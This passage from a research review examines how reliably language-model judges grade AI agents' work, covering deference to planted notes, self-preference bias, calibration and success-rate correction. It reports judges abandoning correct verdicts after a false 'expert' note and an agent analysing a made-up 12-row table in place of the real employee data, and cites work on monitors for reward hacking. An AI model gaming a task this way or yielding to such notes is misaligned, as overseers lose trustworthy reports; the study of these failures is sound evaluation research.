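| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, and the least accurate when a note contradicted each of its correct verdicts. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Sonnet changed only 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen changed 77% (36 of 47) on the database tasks.

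One database task required the agent to add 200 customer records to a table. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked several fields and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a note claiming that an expert had verified failure, the judge again found all 200 rows and correct fields. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It failed the run with a confidence of 0.70 and listed the expert's claim as part of its evidence.

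Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare each changed verdict with the judge's earlier run. The panel classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The other two judges more often invented a reason to change their verdict or stopped investigating too soon.

Access to the environment can be of no use if the judge stops checking too soon. In another database task, the agent had to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees, but it made its own table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note saying that the work was finished, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, the judge had a list of the real tables but never queried them. It reported that the agent seemed to have created sample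 data, called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

When its own evidence is unclear, a judge that is right three quarters of the time should give some weight to an expert's confident opposite verdict. The judge also had no way to detect that the note was false. But deferring was unreasonable for the 200 records, because the material the judge was given showed that the work was correct, and the note gave no reason to doubt it.

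When they took more turns to investigate, the two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often and the two open models changed theirs less often. Brown and colleagues treat this as evidence that telling a judge to work harder won't solve the problem. But they didn't control how long the judges worked. Difficult runs may take longer to investigate and also leave more room for doubt, which could produce the same pattern in the Claude judges.

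The wording of the note had a large effect. In a separate test, Sonnet looked for listed types of error in failed runs. It marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked when a note asserted that the errors were present, and 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. "Definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly", and a claim from an expert had about twice the effect of one from another model. The same claim had less effect in the trajectory than in the judge's instructions.

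Judges were also easier to persuade that good work was bad than the reverse, except on SWE-bench Verified. The confident note overturned 26% of correct verdicts. A very tentative note, whose writer had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished, still overturned 8%. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet. The best was one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. Across the four judges, though, only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned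 only to 16%. Brown and colleagues want judges that can weigh an earlier opinion against what they find. Until such judges exist, it is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

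## Whether judges favour their own model's work

Developers often use the same model as both agent and judge. If the judge is more lenient towards its own model's work, that agent's success rate will be too high, and comparisons with other agents will be unfair. Researchers call this self-preference. Most have looked for it in pairwise comparisons, where the judge picks the better of two answers, one it wrote earlier and one from another model.

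A judge that usually picks its own answers may do so because they are better. Tasks with checkable answers help separate deserved wins from undeserved ones. Suppose a judge and a rival model each attempt 100 maths problems. On 40 of them only the judge is right, and on 10 only the rival is. The judge then compares the two models' answers to those 50 problems. It picks its own in 38 of the 40 cases where it was right, which are deserved wins, and in 6 of the 10 where it was wrong, which are undeserved.

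The judge picked its own answer in 44 of 50 comparisons (88%). That rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because a perfect judge would have picked the same model's answer 40 times (80%), and 38 of the judge's 44 votes for itself (86%) were correct. It is more worrying that the judge chose its own answer in 6 of the 10 comparisons (60%) where only the rival was right.

### How much of the preference is deserved

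In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of fact, and a set of short Python programs that tests could check. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. Picking different answers in the two orders also counted as a tie.

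The table shows three of the judges, with each figure averaged over the seven rivals. The last two columns use only cases where exactly one answer was right.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own answer | Share of these choices that were correct | Chose its own answer when only the rival was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| | Facts | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
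| | Code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| | Facts | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| | Code | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| | Facts | 5.0% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| | Code | 6.5% | 53.4% | 44.4% |

When the large models chose their own answers, it was mostly because those answers were correct. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A judge that always picks the first answer records only ties, so the small model's low figures in the first column don't mean that it was impartial.

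When they were wrong, though, the larger models tended to stick to their own answers more. The 86% for Qwen2.5 72B on maths is the most striking case, but it probably depends on very few problems. Five of the seven figures it averages are exactly 100%, and the other two (against GPT-4o and Mistral Small) are 53% and 50%. Each 100% may come from only a handful of problems, because a weak rival seldom solves one that such a strong model gets wrong.

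One possible explanation is that judges recognise their own work. In an earlier study, from 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models judge summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. But a judge could also choose its own wrong answer without recognising it. If the model misunderstood a problem when solving it, it may well misunderstand the problem again when judging, and would then find the same wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it.

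### Comparing with other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In the example above, they would take the 10 problems that only the rival solved and show the judge the rival's correct answer next to some third model's wrong one. If the judge picked the wrong answer in 5 of the 10 cases, its preference for its own wrong answers would be only 10 percentage points higher than for anyone else's:

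excess self-preference = rate of choosing its own wrong answer − rate of choosing another model's wrong answer

They reran four earlier experiments with this control, including the 2024 one on summaries and the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. For the summaries it reversed: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, after a small check against human judgement.)

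The bias that earlier studies reported did not shrink by 89.6% for every model. On the maths problems, the average reduction was 99%, but models whose excess became negative offset those that still favoured themselves. Qwen2.5 72B was still 20 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's, though this is based on only 20 problems. On the Python programs, seven of the 11 judges kept a statistically significant excess of between 1 and 10 points. So self-preference probably exists for code, but it is much smaller than in the raw figures.

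The control could be misleading if the other models' answers were more obviously wrong than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar results.

### Tasks without an answer key

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers need another reference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three models from other families. They measured a judge's self-preference as the win rate it gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen's a win rate of only 50.0%, so using Llama as the reference would have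 made Qwen seem to favour itself.

By this measure, bias fell with model size, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 2.1 for the 14B version. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models stick to their wrong answers more. However, the 0.5B model may have been unable to judge. Its opponent was Llama 3.1 70B, which should win nearly every comparison. If the 0.5B model deserved to win 8% of comparisons but picked winners at random, it would choose itself 50% of the time and get a bias score of 42 points. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, this model chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse, and chose other models' worse answers just as often.

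For the larger models, the remaining bias is too small to measure reliably. In a check on 100 pairs, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66%, while human annotators gave it 63%. That 3-point difference is larger than the 14B model's 2.1-point bias.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference using pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and any two answers within a quarter of a point counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

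LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three showed no clear bias. How well a model wrote was not clearly related to how biased it was.

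Yang and colleagues' claim that their baseline removes the effects of style is too strong. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so if the judge consistently picks one of them, the pair adds one win and one loss. The baseline therefore equals half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently, whatever kind of answer it prefers. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, its preference for length will still be counted as self-preference.

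### Telling the judge who did the work

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of writing style by giving the judges no model-written text. Each of ten models repeatedly selected 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, such as descriptions of a character or an event. The same ten models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' selections differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

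When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. But some models made better selections than others, and some judges were stricter. After the researchers allowed for both, the difference was 0.003 points among the eight judges that used the scale properly. The other two gave nearly everything the same score or one next to it. With those two included, the difference was 0.18 points, though it was not statistically significant when the researchers let the size of the effect vary between judges.

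The researchers then told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's. Half of these labels were false. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, by 0.43 points on average, and it made no difference which model had really made them. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections labelled as its own without reliably changing the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

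A label can therefore create a preference in a judge that shows none without it, but the label doesn't always raise scores. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. None of these judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts, and shifts of this size would probably change only borderline ones. The risk is greatest in systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", because the request contains the label.

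### Pass-or-fail verdicts and agents' work

A pass-or-fail judge usually has no rival answer in front of it. The equivalent question is whether it wrongly passes its own model's failures more often than other models' failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this using requirements that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as not using commas. Others came from LiveCodeBench, where the researchers turned 5,685 hidden unit tests into yes-or-no rubric items and had 12 judges decide whether programs satisfied them. Their measure is a ratio:

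self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own output / average false-pass rate on output from unrelated models

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 2. On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were too close to 1 to be clear evidence of bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but four of the 12 judges showed no clear self-preference.

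GPT-5's ratio is large, but it doesn't measure how common the errors are. An increase from 0.1% to 2% would also be twentyfold. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the experiment, and 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct.

The ratio also compares different kinds of failure. GPT-5's programs mostly fail on hard problems, while weaker models also make simple mistakes that GPT-5 can easily spot. Pombal and colleagues write that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and the judge's quality, but the twentyfold figure doesn't include that control. The figure could be largely due to the problem Roytburg and colleagues identified, where a judge repeats its own misunderstanding.

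There is less evidence about agents. In the cross-model review by Cuadron and Gupta, the GPT models were more lenient towards their own code whether it was correct or not. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models from three companies build a small task-management service, with 90 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code from 1 to 10. To check for bias towards Anthropic's models, Canedo had GPT-5 rescore 30 of the runs, which gave 28 readable scores.

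| Company whose model wrote the code | Runs | Sonnet's average score | GPT-5's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 7.55 | 8.22 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.94 | 7.94 | 1.00 |
| Google | 10 | 6.60 | 7.67 | 1.08 |

GPT-5 gave higher scores than Sonnet did to all three companies' code, including Anthropic's. Canedo concludes that GPT-5 is more lenient and that neither judge favours its own family. But that test would miss any bias smaller than the difference in leniency. If Sonnet gave Anthropic's code a small bonus, GPT-5's average would still be higher, but by less than for the other companies' code. In the table, the difference is about 0.4 points smaller for Anthropic's code than for Google's. With ten runs or fewer per company and no significance tests, this could easily be chance, so the experiment can't settle whether Sonnet favours Anthropic's code.

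(Canedo also reports that GPT-5 scored the runs 0.42 points higher overall, which can't be right if the difference was at least 0.67 for every company. The published averages suggest that the two unreadable scores were counted as zeros. Without them, the difference is about 0.9 points.)

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that, on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, models preferred their own output to better human work. This comparison doesn't show whether the models favour their own output in particular or model-written work in general. The comparison also lacks Roytburg and colleagues' control, so the models may just have been poor judges of these tasks.

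### What reduces the bias

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warns that some bias may remain because models share so much training data. A smaller model from the same company isn't a safe alternative, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour other models in their own family.

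Choosing a judge from another model family can also make the verdicts less accurate. On the LiveCodeBench items, Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference but was right only 65% of the time. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time across all the models' programs, so it would probably be the better judge of most programs despite its bias, but its accuracy must be lower on its own failed programs. Anyone choosing a judge should measure its errors separately for each agent's runs, because a single accuracy figure would hide self-preference.

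When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families on IFEval, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, though some bias remained. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Judges on a panel can still make the same mistake, as the two judges in BAITBENCH did.

Hiding the author's name is easy, and the experiment by Chae and colleagues is good evidence for doing it. Hiding the author's style is harder. In *Beyond the Surface*, another model rewrote both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. The bias score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This might work for an agent's final report, but rewriting a patch could change what the code does, and a rewritten trajectory would no longer be an exact record of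 the run.

Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges used rubrics than when they compared answers in pairs, but about as much as when they gave a single overall score. A pass-or-fail judge already avoids pairwise comparison, so a rubric may not reduce its bias any further. Rubrics make verdicts easier to check, but even a rubric made of exact, testable requirements didn't prevent self-preference on LiveCodeBench.

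Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise comparison but had the judge choose the better answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The average reduction for the other three was about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Because the method compares two answers, it doesn't transfer directly to a judge that sees one run at a time.

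The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong maths answers 57% of the time when it replied with a single letter, and 19% of the time when it could reason first. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning reduced excess self-preference in some models and increased it in others, particularly the Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce it on IFEval. Reasoning probably helps a judge detect wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, even if it doesn't reduce favouritism.

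## How far a judge's confidence and its success rates can be trusted

A judge that is wrong about one run in five can still be useful if its confidence shows which verdicts people should check. It can also help estimate an agent's overall success rate if someone knows how often the judge makes each kind of error and corrects for those errors.

### What calibration measures

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), which Mohammadi used for the refund-desk judges. With the verdicts grouped by confidence, it is

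ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in the group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.125. It would have been zero if the judge had reported 70% confidence every time, because 14 of its 20 verdicts were right. But as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a constant confidence score doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

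A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The judge in the table scores 0.62.

A predictor can score well on one of these measures and no better than chance on the other. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether small coding agents had succeeded from the probabilities the agents gave to the words they wrote. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on command-line tasks, the rescaled predictions had an ECE of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48. The agent succeeded 22.5% of the time, and a constant guess of 22.5% would get almost exactly the same scores. A method that read the models' internal activations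 did better, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across three models and three kinds of task, but outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models.

### How sure judges are about patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After an agent had written a patch, another agent running the same model explored the patched project with read-only access and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. A second version of the prompt told the reviewing agent to look for bugs first. The benchmark's tests determined whether each patch counted as correct.

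| Model | Patches that passed | Plain review: average estimate | ECE | AUROC | Bug hunt: average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Some of the failed patches were probably correct, since OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. But even if the tests had wrongly failed 30 of each model's 100 patches, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates.

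The low AUROCs are a bigger problem than the high estimates, because a team couldn't safely accept the confident verdicts and check only the rest. The models did at least as well when they estimated their chances before any code existed, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. There is no sign that reading the patch improved the estimates, though the samples are too small to show that it made them worse.

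The bug hunt sometimes found a real fault. One failing patch for the Open Library website added a field to the list that the site requests from its search index. The plain reviewer thought the patch was 85% likely to be correct. The bug-hunting reviewer put the probability at 25% after noticing that a later function still left the field out of its output.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug hunt lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, by 11 and 12 points. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.01, by mathematically rescaling the original estimates, which requires some labelled results but no further reading of the code. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which would be an improvement, but neither difference was statistically significant.

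These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. However, overconfidence also appeared on tasks other than judging patches. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents running GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.24 to 0.66.

### Token probabilities and repeated votes

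Instead of asking for a number, developers can look at the probability the model gives to each possible verdict. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge to read a whole coding trajectory and answer YES or NO. Its score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

On runs by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max, this judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047, compared with 0.283 for an older trained judge. Low error required a lot of training data. A version trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of a version trained on 100,000.

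A badly calibrated judge can still be good at picking the best of several attempts, because that only requires ranking them correctly. Shum and colleagues trained one judge on successful and failed runs in a 2:1 ratio, and another in a 1:8 ratio. When each judge chose among 32 attempts per task, the chosen patches solved 71.0% and 70.6% of the tasks, respectively. But the judges' expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.121 and 0.541, so the same cut-off for a pass would mean very different things for the two judges.

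Calibration may matter more when a judge's scores are the reward in training. In another comparison, two judges were about equally good at picking the best attempt, but an agent trained with the first improved steadily, while training with the second collapsed. The second judge was worse both at calibration and at separating good runs from bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show which weakness caused the collapse.

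Token probabilities from ordinary commercial judges are less useful. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, note that Anthropic doesn't provide them and that OpenAI hides them when its models reason. When they were available and the judge had to answer in a structured format, more than 99% of them were above 0.999. Once a model has written out its reasoning, it gives nearly all the probability to one next word, whether or not the reasoning is sound. On three public sets of factual claims, these probabilities had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.52.

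Agreement among repeated votes was a somewhat better guide to whether a verdict was right. When a judge checked each claim five times, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for claims in news summaries and 0.58 for claims checked against Wikipedia. Qi and colleagues got 0.67 and 0.74 on the same samples from a single judgment by looking for problems in the written reasoning, such as steps that contradicted the verdict. Their method needs labelled examples, and a version fitted to one kind of text usually did worse on another. They didn't test it on agent runs. On Mohammadi's refund-desk runs, repeated votes helped little because the judge usually missed the same faults each time.

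### Choosing a cut-off

Turning a judge's score into a pass-or-fail verdict requires a cut-off, and the right cut-off can differ from task to task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had judges score responses from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. They set a separate cut-off for each judge and environment, because judges used different parts of the scale, and aimed to flag only 5% of honest responses. For Qwen3 235B, the cut-off was 3 for coding, 7 for medical advice and 10 for biographies, where even the maximum score flagged a quarter of the honest responses. These scores measure cheating, but scores for task success could vary in the same way.

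Even a perfectly calibrated judge can wrongly fail a much larger share of good runs on one set of tasks than on another. Suppose a judge gives half of 100 runs a 20% chance of success and the other half a 60% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Then 10 runs in the low group and 30 in the high group are good. If the judge fails every run below 40%, it wrongly fails 10 of the 40 good runs, or 25%. On a harder set of tasks, it might give 90 of 100 runs a 20% chance and only 10 a 60% chance. Both figures could still be exactly right, but the same cut-off would wrongly fail 18 of the 24 good runs, or 75%.

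Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set the cut-off to limit this error directly. Their method takes the scores that a judge gives after each step of a run and decides when to flag the run as a likely failure. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of good runs to flag by mistake. The method has three steps:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes and the judge's score after every step, and divide them into two sets.
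2. On the first set, fit a simple statistical model that estimates the chance of success from the scores so far. Convert each estimate into a ratio of how likely these scores are in a failed run to how likely they are in a successful one.
3. On the second set, record the highest ratio that each successful run ever reached. Set the cut-off so that few successful runs would cross it.

The ratio, with g as the estimated chance of success and π as the overall success rate, is

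M = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

If 60% of runs succeed overall and a run's scores so far suggest a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, meaning that such scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

The method uses each run's highest ratio because checking after every step gives a good run many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of ten independent checks had a 5% chance of flagging a good run, about 40% of good runs would be flagged at least once.

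On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the judge's unadjusted scores flagged 84% of failed runs but also 60% of successful ones, above the user's limit of 40%. E-valuator flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. This is a clear improvement, but few users would want to lose nearly a third of their good runs. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early cut token use by 16% but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

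The guarantee holds only if the labelled runs and the new runs come from the same source, with the same agent, judge and mix of tasks. It no longer holds if developers upgrade the agent or give it harder work. To be 95% sure of flagging at most 5% of good runs, a user needs at least 59 successful runs in the second set. With fewer, the method never flags anything. The limit is an average across all tasks, so the method could flag many more of the good runs on one kind of task. The method doesn't limit false passes, though Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user could swap the roles of successful and failed runs to limit those instead. They tested the method on mathematics and question answering, not on coding or web agents.

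*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits a different error, the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the decision to a person. This method also needs labelled examples from the same source as the cases being judged.

### Correcting a success rate

Someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds doesn't need to find the individual mistakes. Suppose the agent's true success rate is p, and the judge passes a share s of the good runs and a share f of the bad ones. The success rate that the judge reports, q, is then

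q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The table shows the results for a judge that passes 83% of good runs and 20% of bad ones:

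| True success rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of its passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.3% | 32% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 73% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 94% |

The judge overestimates the success rate of agents that actually succeed less than 54% of the time and underestimates it for agents that succeed more often. At 54%, its false passes and false fails cancel out. Its precision, the share of its passes that are correct, also falls from 94% to 32% as agents succeed less often, even though the judge hasn't changed.

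#### How wide the interval becomes

In practice s and f are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. If n is the number of judged runs, and people have labelled m₁ good runs and m₀ bad ones to estimate s and f, the standard error is approximately

√[ q(1 − q)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)

Suppose the judge passes 45.2% of 500 runs, and s and f are each estimated from 100 labelled runs. The corrected rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 51%. If s and f were known exactly, the interval would be 33% to 47%. Ignoring the judge's errors gives a narrower interval, 41% to 50%, but misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

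Judging more runs narrows the interval only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of runs, the interval in this example would be 31% to 49%, because s and f would still be uncertain. Dividing by s − f also magnifies every error, so the correction is of little use for a judge that passes good and bad runs at similar rates.

The 200 labels might be more useful without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen runs of the agent and counted the successes, the interval would be 33% to 47%, narrower than the corrected one. The paper's formulas imply that, even in the most favourable case, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad runs must be right about 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct labelling. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier set.

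In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten points. But the corrected success rate in that example is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. On the Chatbot Arena data, their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

#### Why the labelled runs must be similar

A judge is more likely to save work if the same labelled runs can be used to correct the scores of many agents. The new runs can have a different success rate from the labelled ones, which is an advantage over some other corrections. Prediction-powered inference, for example, takes the judge's reported rate and adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased if the labelled set has a different success rate from the new runs.

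But s and f must be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic if the judge and its prompt stay the same. This is often unrealistic for coding agents. The false-pass rate of Li's judges was at least 21 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half.

With a difference that large, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose f is 20% for weaker agents but 41% for a new, stronger one that truly succeeds on 60% of its tasks, while s is 83% for both. The judge passes 66% of the new agent's runs. Correcting with the old f gives 73%, which is more than twice as far from the true 60%. If the judge's pass rate is below f, the formula gives an impossible negative success rate, which may mean that f is wrong for these runs.

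### Thirty judges of phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, measured these effects on agents that operate Android phones. Their benchmark, MOBILEJUDGEBENCH, has 931 recorded runs by four agents on tasks from six earlier benchmarks. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four on each, and discussed any disagreements. They judged 52.8% of the runs successful.

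The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. Some methods show the judge every screenshot, while others show mainly the last one or a text description of the screens. The simplest method, the researchers' own baseline, shows up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. It was the most accurate with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two.

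The table shows six of the judges. The middle three columns are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows how well each judge preserved the order of 24 success rates, one for each agent on each benchmark. A value of 1 means the order matched perfectly.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Good runs passed (s) | Bad runs passed (f) | Success rate reported | Match with true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
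| Baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 96% | 15% | 58% | 0.97 |
| AgentRewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 87% | 13% | 52% | 0.97 |
| AndroidArena, Qwen2.5-VL | 84.6% | 91% | 23% | 59% | 0.84 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 98% | 40% | 71% | 0.92 |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 67% | 7% | 39% | 0.69 |
| A3 (sub-goals), GPT-5 mini | 78.1% | 64% | 6% | 37% | 0.90 |

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can therefore produce success rates of 71% and 37% for the same runs. A paper that gave only one of these figures would badly mislead readers about how good the agents were.

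Wang and colleagues write that a judge that misclassifies 10% to 15% of runs can shift rankings substantially, and that differences between judges moved agents by up to 13 places. The largest moves must have come from less accurate judges, because the eight judges that misclassified 10% to 15% of runs had order scores of 0.94 to 0.97. Those scores correspond to typical moves of about two places and are too high for any agent to have moved 13.

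Even the correct order is partly arbitrary. Seven of the 24 success rates lie between 49% and 54%, and each is based on only 20 to 53 runs, so changing one or two verdicts could reorder them. The list also ranks scores from different benchmarks together, unlike a real leaderboard.

Precision didn't predict how well a judge preserved the order, although Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision. A judge can have high precision just because it rejects many runs, as AndroidArena's method with Claude does. F1 and accuracy were much better predictors, at least on this set, where about half of the runs succeeded.

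#### Models that reject and models that accept

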